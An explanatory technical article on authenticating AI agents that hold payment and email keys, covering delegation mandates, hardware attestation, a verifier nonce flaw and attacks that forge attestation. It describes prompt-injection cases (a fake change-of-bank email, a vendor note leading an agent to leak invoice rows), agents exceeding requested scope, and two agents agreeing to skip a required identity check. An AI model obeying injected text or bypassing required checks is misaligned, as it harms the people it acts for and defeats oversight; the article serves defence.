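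Sambrook and Sovio ran a separate test with no registered hash. Without the protections, attacks succeeded in 26 of 30 trials on one model and all 30 on another. With human review required, none succeeded, but no person reviewed the requests. They timed out, which counted as refusals. In the tests of legitimate work, the software approved such requests automatically, and all 20 tasks that the models attempted went through. The experiments therefore don't show whether a human reviewer could tell attacks from legitimate requests.

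The fixed rules add very little delay. A request took about 10 milliseconds with the emulator, and with a TPM nearly all of the delay was the chip's slow signing. The AI check added about a second. It could handle only about 0.8 requests per second on the researchers' graphics card, so with 20 agents using the emulator the average wait reached 23.6 seconds. Delays like these are tolerable for paying suppliers but far too long for signing every web request. An operator could drop the AI check and keep the guarantee, but more requests would then go to people.

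### Passing authority from a person to an agent

The company cannot register every payment of the quarter in advance, so the payments key also needs a general rule. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025), such a rule should let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has allowed. The paper extends OAuth and its login counterpart, OpenID Connect, with three linked tokens. The first is an ordinary token that identifies the user, the second describes the agent, and the third is a delegation token signed by the user. The delegation token contains the permissions and an expiry time. It also references the other two tokens, for example by their hashes, so nobody can attach the same permission to another agent.

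South and colleagues want an agent's limits written in a structured form that ordinary software can enforce, such as a list of the accounts or folders it may use. An instruction not to reveal "sensitive data" is easier to write, but it is open to interpretation, and a language model may misread it or follow an injected instruction instead. South and colleagues suggest that a model translate a plain-language request into structured rules, which the person then corrects and approves. Such rules can list resources more easily than they can describe open-ended tasks, so the agent may still do the wrong thing with a folder it is allowed to use.

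Permissions are harder to check when agents act in a chain. Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed token format that lets a service check every step from the last agent back to the person who started the chain.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's proposal, the Agent Authenticator, adds hardware keys and passkeys to this kind of delegation. For the purchasing agent and its bank, the authenticator (the separate program that holds the keys) would work as follows:

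1. The bank sends a fresh random number. The authenticator creates a key for this agent and this bank only, and produces a hardware attestation that includes the number.
2. The authenticator shows the finance manager a draft mandate in plain language. The manager signs the mandate's hash with an ordinary passkey, and the bank stores the mandate with the new public key.
3. When the agent wants to pay, the runtime (the program that launched the agent and controls its network connections) reads the bank's address from the live connection. The model cannot supply or change this address, just as a person using a passkey cannot.
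4. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If it passes, the authenticator signs the address, the bank's challenge, the payment details, the mandate's hash and a counter that goes up with every use.
5. If the mandate requires fresh approval, the manager's phone shows the payment, and the manager signs that one request with the passkey. Nobody can reuse the approval for another payment.
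6. The bank checks all of this itself and issues a short-lived token tied to the agent's key. A counter that fails to rise suggests that someone has cloned the key, and the bank revokes it.

A passkey signs a hash, which means nothing to a human reader, so the manager depends on the authenticator to describe the mandate honestly.

An agent may pass part of its authority to another agent if its mandate permits this. The second mandate can only be narrower in its services, actions and duration, and it cannot allow weaker key protection. A helper that pays freight bills might have permission to send €500 to either of two hauliers until Friday. Narrowing each mandate doesn't limit the helpers' total spending, so they need a shared tally, as two copies of the agent do.

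Ganesan's assurance levels run from AL0 to AL3, so a bank can require "AL2 or higher" without studying every manufacturer's attestation format.

| Level | How the authenticator protects the key |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In software |
| AL1 | In the operating system's key store without separate hardware, or with only a cloud workload identity |
| AL2 | In dedicated hardware such as a TPM, with no isolation for the other software on the computer |
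| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with a measurement of the runtime |

The authenticator also records each request it signs or refuses, including the agent, the mandate, the action and the outcome. It signs the records with a separate key, and each record contains the hash of the previous one, so a later change breaks the chain. Every signature the bank receives includes the latest hash, which gives the bank evidence if the company alters its records afterwards. The authenticator handles only actions that need a credential. Records of other actions, such as editing a local file, come from the runtime and are labelled as runtime records.

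Ganesan has not built the full system or measured its speed, security or ease of use, and the paper's security analysis is informal. Ganesan predicts that the design would contain the GitHub attack, because a mandate would name the repositories the agent may use. This works only if the mandate leaves out the private repositories, so a user who wants help with all their repositories would get little protection.

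### A mandate for the payments key

Using the fields in Ganesan's design, the company's mandate could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Key | Hash of the payments public key |
| Authenticator | The company's signing server, at AL2 or higher |
| Service | `payments.bank.example` |
| Permitted actions | Transfers of up to €5,000 to accounts on the supplier list with the stated hash, and up to €50,000 a month in total |
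| Fresh approval | Any transfer above €2,000, and the first payment to any account |
| Delegation | None |
| Valid | 1 January to 31 March 2027 |
| Signed by | The finance manager's passkey |

The list's hash matters because otherwise an agent with access to the list could add a fraudster's account to it.

Suppose the agent asks to pay €1,450 to a steel supplier it pays every month. The account is on the list and the amount is below both limits, so the authenticator signs and the bank pays. The agent then reads an email saying the supplier has changed banks, and asks to send €1,450 to the new account. That account isn't on the list, so the authenticator refuses. The manager can't override this from a phone. Someone has to confirm the change with the supplier and sign a new mandate. Finally, the agent asks to pay €3,800 to the supplier's usual account. The mandate permits this only with fresh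 approval, so the bank rejects the payment unless the manager's signature comes with it.

Under this mandate, a dishonest supplier on the list could still send invoices for steel it never delivered. Twenty-five payments of €2,000 would use up the monthly limit without triggering an approval request. Checking each payment against a purchase order would prevent most of this fraud.

For consumer purchases, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already defines similar documents. A Checkout Mandate secures what the customer is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate covers the payment. Both can serve as evidence in a dispute. Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance in April 2026 and released a version for purchases an agent makes while the customer is away. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, argues that because payment systems now assume a person is present at checkout, they need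 standard mandates.

A mandate that checks one action at a time can also miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. Injected text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the agent may send files, so every check passes. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files came from which data. Blocking every action the monitor flagged or could not assess cut one test agent's harmful actions from 52 to 6 in 120 runs, and completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100. The monitor works less well when its log of the agent's actions has gaps.

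Agents also overstep when no attacker is involved. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that stayed inside the permitted workspace but did more than they were asked.

### Whether people read what they approve

Both designs send doubtful cases to a person, and people who see many approval requests tend to stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern safe commands, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor show 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

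The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so a finance manager might do better. Anthropic was also promoting an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The company still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Other studies have found similar problems with user approval. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make the command's effect clear (some reports involved both).

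Better approval prompts help people catch harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the harmful requests. The share was 32.5% among people who also saw the exact details, the user's original restrictions and a full log, and 24.2% among people who saw the same facts arranged to show the consequence. The difference between those last two groups could be chance, since each had only 20 people. Approval of legitimate requests also fell, from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the consequence. These volunteers caught far more than Anthropic's testers did, possibly because half of their requests were harmful. The testers saw a single dangerous command among many safe ones, which is closer to a finance manager's situation.

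The company should therefore set its approval threshold so that the manager sees a few requests a week rather than dozens a day. Each request should show the supplier, the amount, the matching purchase order and anything unusual. Users of Anthropic's agent rejected 39% of the plans it presented and 3% of its individual permission requests, which suggests people examine a whole proposal more closely than a single step. The manager might therefore pay more attention to one weekly batch of payments than to the same payments presented one by one.

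### Identifying the program that asks

The authenticator should sign only for the agent, so it has to identify which program is making a request. Ganesan notes that most desktop operating systems cannot prove which process requested a signature. The proposed authenticator accepts requests only from programs it launched and their descendants, and checks their code signatures where the operating system allows it. Malware with administrator rights can defeat these checks.

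Malware may not need those rights. If the agent installs a malicious package, the package's installation script runs as a descendant of the agent and passes the check. The payments mandate would still limit the script to paying suppliers on the list, which would be of little use to most thieves. The email key is riskier, because the script could use it to write to any supplier in the company's name.

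The company can reduce this risk by running the agent in its own virtual machine and the authenticator on a separate server that accepts connections only from that machine. Malware on an employee's laptop then has no direct way to request a signature. Because malware inside the virtual machine can still request one, the agent should install and test unfamiliar packages in another machine without access to the authenticator.

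## Producing and checking a hardware attestation

The bank needs evidence that the company really runs the purchasing agent in a dedicated virtual machine, with the software it described. A hardware attestation can provide that evidence once a verifier has compared the measurements in it with the expected values.

Suppose the company rents a server with an NVIDIA GPU and an Intel processor that supports TDX. It runs the agent there with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, so the company can hash the model file itself.

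### Who does what

In *RFC 9334* (2023), Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues set out the IETF's architecture for remote attestation, known as RATS. Its main roles are:

| Role | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about its own state | The rented server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs the evidence | Intel and NVIDIA |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the expected measurements | The operating system's vendor and the company |
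| Verifier | Checks the evidence and signs a result | A service that the bank trusts |
| Relying party | Decides what to allow | The bank |

The result can reach the bank in two ways. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to the bank and to any supplier that asks. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the bank, which forwards it to the verifier. The passport model saves work when an agent makes many requests, but if a result is valid for an hour, the bank may rely on information up to an hour old.

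The bank could check the evidence itself, but each hardware platform has its own format. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Trustee, an open-source verifier that has to treat Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines as four platforms because Microsoft's Azure cloud adds its own wrapper to each maker's evidence. The code for each platform reads data that an attacker may have written, and a bug in the code for one platform can compromise the checks for all of them. In the paper's alternative, the attester supplies the checking code with its evidence, and the verifier runs that code in a sandbox. The signed result includes the code's hash, so the bank can decide which checking code to accept.

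### One exchange from start to finish

The signing in this example follows the description of TDX in *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026). The verifier's checks follow *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), which describes their company's system for running confidential software on clusters of servers.

1. The verifier sends the server a fresh random number N, called a nonce.
2. The agent's program generates a short-lived key pair, hashes N together with the public key P, and passes the hash to the processor.
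3. The processor produces a report containing that hash, the measurements and its own firmware version. A separate protected program on the server signs the report with an attestation key that Intel has certified.
4. The verifier follows the certificates up to an Intel root key that it already holds, confirms that Intel has not revoked any of them, and checks the signature.
5. It rejects the report if the firmware is older than the minimum version it accepts, since old firmware may have known flaws.
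6. It hashes N and P itself and compares the answer with the hash in the report.
7. It compares the measurements with the expected values and signs a result.
8. The bank applies its own policy. For example, it might accept transfers above €2,000 only if the result is less than ten minutes old.

The nonce shows that the processor signed the report after the verifier chose N. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, it doesn't show when the measurements were taken. They may date from start-up, weeks earlier. A signed timestamp could replace the nonce, but many TEEs have no trusted clock.

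### Putting the agent's key in the report

TDX and SEV-SNP reports both have 64 bytes for data that the software chooses. The agent can fill them with

D = SHA-512(N | P)

The verifier knows N and has received P, so it can recompute D. If the values match, software on the attested machine requested that the report include P. The bank can then connect later signatures made with that key to the machine.

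If the report contained the nonce N but not the agent's public key P, an attacker between the agent and the verifier could pass N to the genuine server, collect a genuine report, and return it with the attacker's public key, P′. The certificates, firmware, nonce and measurements would all be correct. The verifier would vouch for P′, and the attacker could then sign payment requests from a laptop running any software. When P is included in the hash D, replacing P with P′ changes D and the check fails. This stops the simple substitution, but not every way of relaying a genuine report.

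Binding also depends on what else runs in the virtual machine, because any program there that can request a report can insert its own key. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem on machines with a TPM by using Linux access controls to let only one program request reports, and by measuring the file that contains those access rules. The agent's program must also never export the private key.

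The server can include the report in the certificate it presents when setting up an encrypted connection. The other side checks the report during setup and so knows that the report belongs to that connection.

### Tying a TPM's key to a genuine chip

A TPM signs its reports, called quotes, with an attestation key that it generates itself, so the manufacturer has never seen the key and cannot have certified it. Without a further check, malware could generate an ordinary key, pass it off as an attestation key, and sign false measurements.

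The encrypted secret described earlier prevents this. The certificate issuer encrypts it to the TPM's endorsement key and binds it to a hash of the attestation key's public half and attributes. The TPM releases the secret only if a key with that hash is loaded in it, so a key that malware made elsewhere fails. One of the attributes, `restricted`, stops the TPM from using the key to sign outside data that imitates a quote, so malware on the same machine cannot get forged measurements signed.

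The endorsement certificate identifies the chip's manufacturer but not its owner. Birkholz and colleagues note that a business may not want to admit every healthy laptop of a given make to its network. A company should therefore record the endorsement keys of its machines when it buys them.

A TPM keeps measurements in 24 registers. Software cannot write a chosen value to a register, but can only extend it:

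new value = H(old value | measurement)

If a register starts at zero and receives the hash b of a bootloader and then the hash k of a kernel, it ends at H(H(0 | b) | k). Leaving out b or changing the order gives a different value, and malware that loads later has no practical way to restore the expected value.

Each program in the boot chain hashes the next one and sends the hash to the TPM. The TPM doesn't examine the software itself, so the measurements are only as reliable as the first program in the chain. D'Onghia and Lioy distinguish this process, called measured boot, from secure boot, which checks signatures and halts if one is wrong. With measured boot alone, an altered program still runs, and the verifier has to detect the change.

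### The missing freshness check in Project Veraison

A verifier can leave out the nonce check without anyone noticing, because honest exchanges still succeed. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found this mistake in Project Veraison, an open-source reference verifier for RATS.

Veraison's `tpm-enacttrust` module, one of its two for TPM evidence, checked a quote's signature and register values but never compared the quote's nonce with the one Veraison had created for the session. An attacker who had recorded one good quote could alter the machine and keep sending the old quote. Veraison would return a positive verdict for as long as the key and the expected values stayed the same. The signed result included the session's nonce, which made it look as if Veraison had compared the two.

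Sokolov found the problem while testing signed records of AI agents' actions. An earlier test, using a simple verifier built for the purpose, had produced four verdicts, including one for expired evidence. Veraison could reproduce all but the expired-evidence verdict, and a search of the module's code found no mention of the nonce. Veraison's other TPM module, `parsec-tpm`, had the same gap. Three modules for other platforms, including AMD SEV-SNP, did check the nonce.

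The repair adds one line of code that copies the nonce out of the quote and a short policy that compares it with the session's nonce. The two values use different text encodings, so the policy has to convert one first or it would reject legitimate quotes. With both parts, Veraison accepted a quote in the session it was made for and rejected the same quote in a later one. Sokolov reported the flaw on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that extracts the nonce and adds tests for replay, and a maintainer approved it. That change does not include Sokolov's comparison policy, so anyone using Veraison with TPM evidence should confirm that their own setup makes the comparison.

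Sokolov used a software emulation of a TPM and gave Veraison the attestation key directly, without tracing it to a manufacturer. The test therefore did not measure how well a real chip protects its keys. The flaw is in the verifier's code, which handles quotes from real and emulated TPMs the same way. The evidence on `parsec-tpm` is weaker, because Sokolov read that module's code but did not run it. The company can test any verifier for the same mistake by recording a good report and submitting it again in a new session.

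### Writing the acceptance rule

For the purchasing agent, the report should cover five items:

| Item | Who hashes it | Who supplies the expected value | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot software | The processor hashes the first part, and each program hashes the next | The cloud provider and the operating system's vendor | Security patches |
| Agent program | The boot software | The company, from its own build | Every release |
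| Model file | The agent program, before loading it | The model's developer | A model upgrade |
| System prompt | The agent program | The company | Any edit |
| Tool list | The agent program | The company | Adding or updating a tool |

TDX has registers that software can extend after start-up, as in a TPM, so the agent program can add the last three hashes before it begins work. SEV-SNP measures only what the machine loads at launch, so the company would need a virtual TPM for the rest.

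The verifier could then accept the agent's public key P for one hour if all of these conditions hold:

- The certificates lead to Intel's root key, and Intel has not revoked any of them.
- The firmware is at least as new as the verifier's minimum version.
- Debugging is off, because a debugger could read the virtual machine's memory.
- The report contains SHA-512(N | P), and the verifier created N within the past minute and has not accepted it before.
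- All five measurements are on the current list.
- The GPU's own report passes its checks.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tests a smaller rule of this kind. Just before each call to the model, a monitor compares the model, the tools and a hash of the system prompt with approved versions, and refuses the request if any differ. The test was a simulation that ran the checks in the same process, without signed reports or measurement of the host machine. It shows how such a rule works but doesn't produce evidence that an outsider could rely on.

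The company supplies the expected hashes of its prompt and tool list. If the attested hashes match these, the bank knows the company hasn't changed either one since registering it, but the bank can't tell from a hash whether the prompt is sensible. Someone the bank trusts would have to read the prompt to judge that.

### Keeping the expected values current

When the operating system's vendor patches the kernel, the kernel's hash changes and the verifier rejects the agent even though nothing is wrong with it. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates caused such false alarms in Keylime, an open-source attestation system for TPMs.

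The company has to get the new kernel's hash from a source it trusts, add it to the list, update its machines, and then remove the old hash. If it removes the old hash too early, machines still waiting for the update stop working. If it leaves the old hash on the list, an attacker can start a machine with the old, vulnerable kernel and still pass attestation.

Monthly patches, weekly agent releases, four model upgrades a year and one change a week to the prompt or tools would require 120 updates to the list each year (12 + 52 + 4 + 52). Missing an update can stop payments, and bad software can get through if an update is careless. Maintaining the list is the main ongoing work of attestation, since the hardware needs little attention by comparison.

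With a single combined hash, the verifier would need an expected value for every valid combination of the five items. If the company allows an old and a new version of each item during a changeover, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The server should therefore send a log of the individual measurements along with the signed register values. The verifier recomputes the registers from the log to confirm that nobody has altered it, and then checks each entry separately, which requires only ten expected values.

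Asad and colleagues offer a way to reduce the upkeep. Their system often downloads the application after the virtual machine has started, so the launch measurement doesn't cover it. Instead, the machine's measured configuration can contain a list of permitted applications. This gives the strongest guarantee, but the list has to be rebuilt with every change. Alternatively, the configuration can contain the customer's public key, and the machine runs only applications signed with the matching private key. The measurement then stays the same across releases, but a verifier can tell from the report only who approved the program, not which version is running. An old release with a known flaw would still pass unless the system also enforced a minimum version, and anyone who stole the signing key could run any program.

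### Models on GPUs

Large models usually run on GPUs, and NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can produce their own attestations. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) traces the process on an H100. NVIDIA builds a secret identity key into each chip. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from its built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, then certifies that key with the identity key.

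A checking program in the virtual machine follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, in case someone has tampered with the driver that supplies part of the chain, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked. The GPU's report contains 64 measurements of parts such as firmware and configuration settings. The program compares these with signed lists of expected values from NVIDIA, so the company using the GPU doesn't have to maintain the lists itself.

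The agent program, which runs on the processor, hashes the model file before sending the weights to the GPU. This hash provides evidence of the model's identity, which the GPU's report does not include.

The GPU's report also depends on the processor's report, because the program that checks the GPU runs inside the virtual machine. An altered virtual machine could ignore a failed check or copy the weights before encrypting them for the GPU. The verifier therefore needs proof of the virtual machine's software before it can trust what that software reports about the GPU. NVIDIA's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine on the processor. In Schambach and colleagues' system, the virtual machine starts the GPU check and sends both reports to one service. The application gets its decryption keys only after the service has approved both reports and a measurement of the application.

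If the company's model needs several GPUs, the company's acceptance rule should also require a hardware generation that encrypts the direct links between them. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 does not encrypt those links or the GPU's own memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes encrypted links in the newer Blackwell generation.

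Confidential mode slows the model down. Schambach and colleagues ran an eight-billion-parameter model on an H200 and measured a throughput gap of about 63% compared with an unprotected setup when handling one request at a time, and 35% with batches of 64. An agent that processes a few hundred invoices a month can tolerate the slowdown, but a busy customer service system would need more GPUs.

If the company rents its model from a provider that offers no attestation, it could check the answers instead. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes that a verifier rerun recorded requests on a known copy of the model and compare the outputs. Suppose the provider has secretly substituted a model that gives a detectably different answer to a share ε of requests. It passes n randomly chosen checks with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. After 100 checks without a mismatch, the verifier can be 95%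 confident that ε is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

This requires access to a copy of the model, and the same input must give nearly the same output each time. Zhou compared nine models and found that their consistency differed by up to a factor of 5.8.

### What the measurements leave out

The acceptance rule covers only things that exist before the agent starts work. The supplier emails the agent reads arrive later, so an instruction injected through one of them doesn't change any of the measurements.

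The agent's memory poses a similar problem if the agent saves notes about each supplier, because the notes change daily and the verifier has no expected value for them. The company can still record a hash of the notes each night, which would help an investigator find when a false bank account number first appeared.

A hardware attestation also reveals little about outside tools. The tool list can fix the address of a freight-price service, but the operator can change the service's code at any time. In the simulation for *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, nobody rechecks the agents that a request reaches later, in another office or organisation.

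An attacker who exploits a bug can alter the measured software in memory while it runs, without changing the hash taken at start-up. Schambach and colleagues describe a simpler route, in which an administrator of Kubernetes, a common system for running software on many servers, can open a command line inside a correctly attested virtual machine. Their design gives secrets only to the measured application and disables the functions that would copy its memory.

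The largest gap in a hardware attestation is that it does not prove how an agent will behave. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) explain in *Who Governs the Machine?* that proving which program is running also proves what it will do, if the program is fixed and always follows a predictable path. This does not hold for an agent that runs on a language model, which can pay one invoice correctly and fall for a fraud in the next even though its measurement has not changed.

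### Capability attestation

Several proposals would add evidence about what an agent is able or allowed to do, often called capability attestation. Zhou's version starts from the fact that an agent can acquire a new tool while its program, and therefore its attestation, stays the same. A certificate ties the agent's key to a hash of its complete tool list:

T = SHA-256(every tool's name, version, code hash and permissions)

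Before each access, the verifier recomputes T from the current tools and refuses access if T has changed. Changes to the agent's memory don't affect T, so they don't trigger false alarms. For closed-source tools, the code hash covers only the public description, so the provider can change the code without changing the hash. The list of current tools also has to come from measured software, because a compromised agent could leave a tool out.

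Kurtz and Krawiecka suggest fixing the tool set at start-up and including it in the hardware measurement, so that one report covers the program, the model and the tools. They call this speculative and note that tools that are harmless alone may be dangerous together. For example, the purchasing agent could use its email and code publishing tools to leak a confidential negotiation in a public package. They also describe another team's experiment in which two agents agreed to skip an identity check that their policy required. The models apparently treated the policy as negotiable, which is another reason to have ordinary software enforce it.

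Standards work is at an early stage. *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Huang, 2025) proposed adding claims about an agent's functional, reasoning and operational capabilities to a standard attestation format. The draft expired in December 2025 without adoption by an IETF working group. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents*, another draft submitted to the IETF, covers the integrity of the model's weights, the origin of its training data and limits on the data it may use. Hardware can support the claim about weights, because software can hash them. Hardware cannot verify reasoning ability or the origin of training data, so a token's claims about those would only be somebody's signed assertions.

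Other designs attest to what happens while the agent works. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026), a TEE runs a publicly known safety filter around a private agent. It signs a hash of the input and output with each response, so a user can confirm, without seeing the agent's code, that the filter ran. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) combines measurements of the model, data, policies, input and result in one report. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) goes further and attests whether the observed actions of an agent on a shared supercomputer fit its authorised job. These designs come closer to attesting behaviour, but a filter can miss an attack, and an action that fits the job can still be a mistake.

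Measuring the purchasing agent's tool list is worth the small extra effort because it could show the bank that the agent has no tool for editing the approved supplier list. The bank still has to enforce the mandate's limits on every payment, since the measurement could not show that the agent read an invoice correctly.

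## How attestation has been forged, and the defences

The private keys behind the company's attestation reports are inside the rented server. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that on an Intel machine, a protected program derives a certification key from secrets in the processor, and Intel issues a certificate for the public half. The program uses this key to certify the attestation key that signs reports. Someone who extracts the certification key can forge a report with the expected measurements, the verifier's nonce and any public key, and sign it on a laptop. A verifier that performs every check correctly still accepts the report, because Intel's certificate is genuine and the signatures are valid.

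Researchers have extracted such keys by tapping a server's memory and, on one generation of AMD processors, with software alone. An attacker can also pass attestation without extracting a key, by using an uncompromised machine to produce the attestation for a compromised one.

### Keys read from encrypted memory

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted certification keys from Intel servers that had every available security update. They disclosed the attack in October 2025 and presented it at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. It uses an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and exposes the traffic to a recording device. Earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 using second-hand parts, tweezers and simple soldering irons.

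The processor encrypts everything it writes to protected memory, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Suppose a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address. An observer without the encryption key sees two different ciphertexts, and learning one answer is enough to decode all the others. A program that signs a report also handles a limited set of values, in an order that depends on its private key. The researchers recovered this private key from the repeated ciphertexts in a single signing operation.

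Intel's earlier design for PCs didn't have this weakness, and it also detected when someone replaced the contents of memory with an old copy. Intel dropped these protections on servers to raise the amount of memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB. It has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors, so they will keep the weakness.

The attacker needs physical access and control of the server's operating system. An operator attacking its own machine already has both. For anyone else, the attack would fit into a maintenance visit. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of an attack that takes three minutes, and *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives a time of about 15 minutes.

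Two attacks disclosed a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, exploit the same kind of encryption on older servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap reads the encrypted traffic, as TEE.fail does, and extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek. Battering RAM redirects memory accesses, so an attacker can change protected data as well as read it. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs about $1,000 for WireTap and under $50 for Battering RAM. Both attacks work against SGX, an older Intel feature that isolates a single program (an enclave) rather than a whole virtual machine.

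| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Hardware attacked | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical | Under $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to SGX-protected memory, and a way past AMD's attestation |
| WireTap | Physical | About $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | An Intel attestation key |
| TEE.fail | Physical | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | An Intel certification key, and keys in use inside an AMD virtual machine |
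| BadFuse | Control of the host's software and firmware | None | AMD EPYC Milan | The seed behind all of that chip's attestation keys |

Chuang and colleagues recovered a signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's newer processors. The library's code runs in constant time to prevent timing attacks, and the processor was hiding encrypted memory from the host's software. Neither defence works against a device on the memory bus. If the purchasing agent keeps its payments key in a TEE's memory, an attacker with an interposer could therefore try to extract that key directly, without attacking attestation.

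### What the forger can do with a stolen key

Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to certify their own attestation keys, which they could then use to sign any SGX or TDX report. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as UpToDate, Intel's highest status. That status covers the processor and its firmware. A verifier that also compared the measurements with expected values would have caught this forgery, but a forger can copy the expected values.

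The researchers also got past NVIDIA's GPU attestation in applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX machines. They forged the processor's report and presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer, with nothing trustworthy connecting it to the machine doing the work. A programming notebook and a front end for a language model both passed attestation while running without TEE protection. An agent's operator could use the same method to claim to run an approved model with an approved tool list while running something else.

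In another test, the researchers attacked a non-production copy of BuilderNet, a system that uses TDX to keep Ethereum transactions private while operators assemble them into blocks. A malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of customers without detection.

### One master key for a whole network

Secret Network, a blockchain with a market value of about $57 million at the time, runs its contracts inside SGX to keep their data private. All of its validators, the computers that confirm transactions, share one master key, and each stores it in an enclave. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to get the master key, without forging a report or stealing the machine's certification key. The WireTap researchers had already joined Secret Network's test network with a forged report and received the network's secret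 seed as a new member.

Adding operators makes this design weaker. If each of 100 operators has an independent 1% chance of exposing the key in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Having more operators helps with checking results, because one honest operator can report that the others' answers are wrong. A company that runs its agent on ten servers should not release the same decryption key to every machine that passes attestation, because a break-in at one server would expose the data on all ten.

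### AMD's versioned keys

AMD's first TEEs signed every report with a key that stayed the same through firmware updates. An attacker could reinstall old, flawed firmware, extract the key, and forge reports for the newest version. With SEV-SNP, AMD introduced keys that depend on the firmware version.

Each chip has a secret root seed. In simplified form, the root is s₂₅₅, and repeated hashing produces a seed for each lower version number:

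sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Version 10 of the firmware receives the seed s₁₀. It can calculate s₉ = H(s₁₀) and every earlier seed, but calculating s₁₁ would mean reversing the hash. If version 3 has a flaw, an attacker who exploits it learns s₃ and the older seeds. A verifier that requires version 10 or later rejects anything the attacker signs with keys derived from them. The real scheme repeats this hash chain for three layers of firmware and derives the signing key from the final result.

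All of this depends on keeping the root seed secret. Anyone who has it can hash it 245 times to get s₁₀, or fewer times to get the seed of any later version, including versions AMD has not released yet.

In an attack published in May 2026, Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan processors, the first generation to support SEV-SNP. They combined two weaknesses. The first, MilanLaunchy, is in the security processor's startup code, which AMD cannot change after manufacture. It let them run their own program by installing an old firmware release. The second, BadFuse, is in the protection of the fuses, the permanent bits in the silicon that store the seed. AMD blocked software from reading the fuses but did not properly block writing to them, which let the researchers learn the seed indirectly.

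The attacker has to control the host's software and be able to replace its firmware, which an administrator can often do remotely. In 2021 other researchers extracted these seeds from three generations of AMD chips, including Milan, by disturbing the voltage, but that required physical access. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers even if all the host's software is hostile, so AMD's guarantee should cover the new attack.

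In *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), a bulletin published on 12 May, AMD describes the first weakness as a legacy attack that it mitigated in 2021, and says the attack is not possible on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. The bulletin covers the EPYC 7003 series, its embedded versions and the Threadripper PRO 59x5 WX series. The Threadripper chips don't have versioned keys, so the danger is that someone plants malicious firmware before delivery. For those chips, AMD recommends controls that prevent unauthorised changes to the firmware storage.

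According to Shen and Qin, AMD said BadFuse required no action because the attack depends on the earlier weakness. This is a poor answer for anyone who relies on attestation, because the attacker chooses which firmware to install and the chip still accepts the vulnerable release. AMD created versioned keys to stop a flaw in old firmware from undermining reports about new firmware, but they no longer prevent this on Milan.

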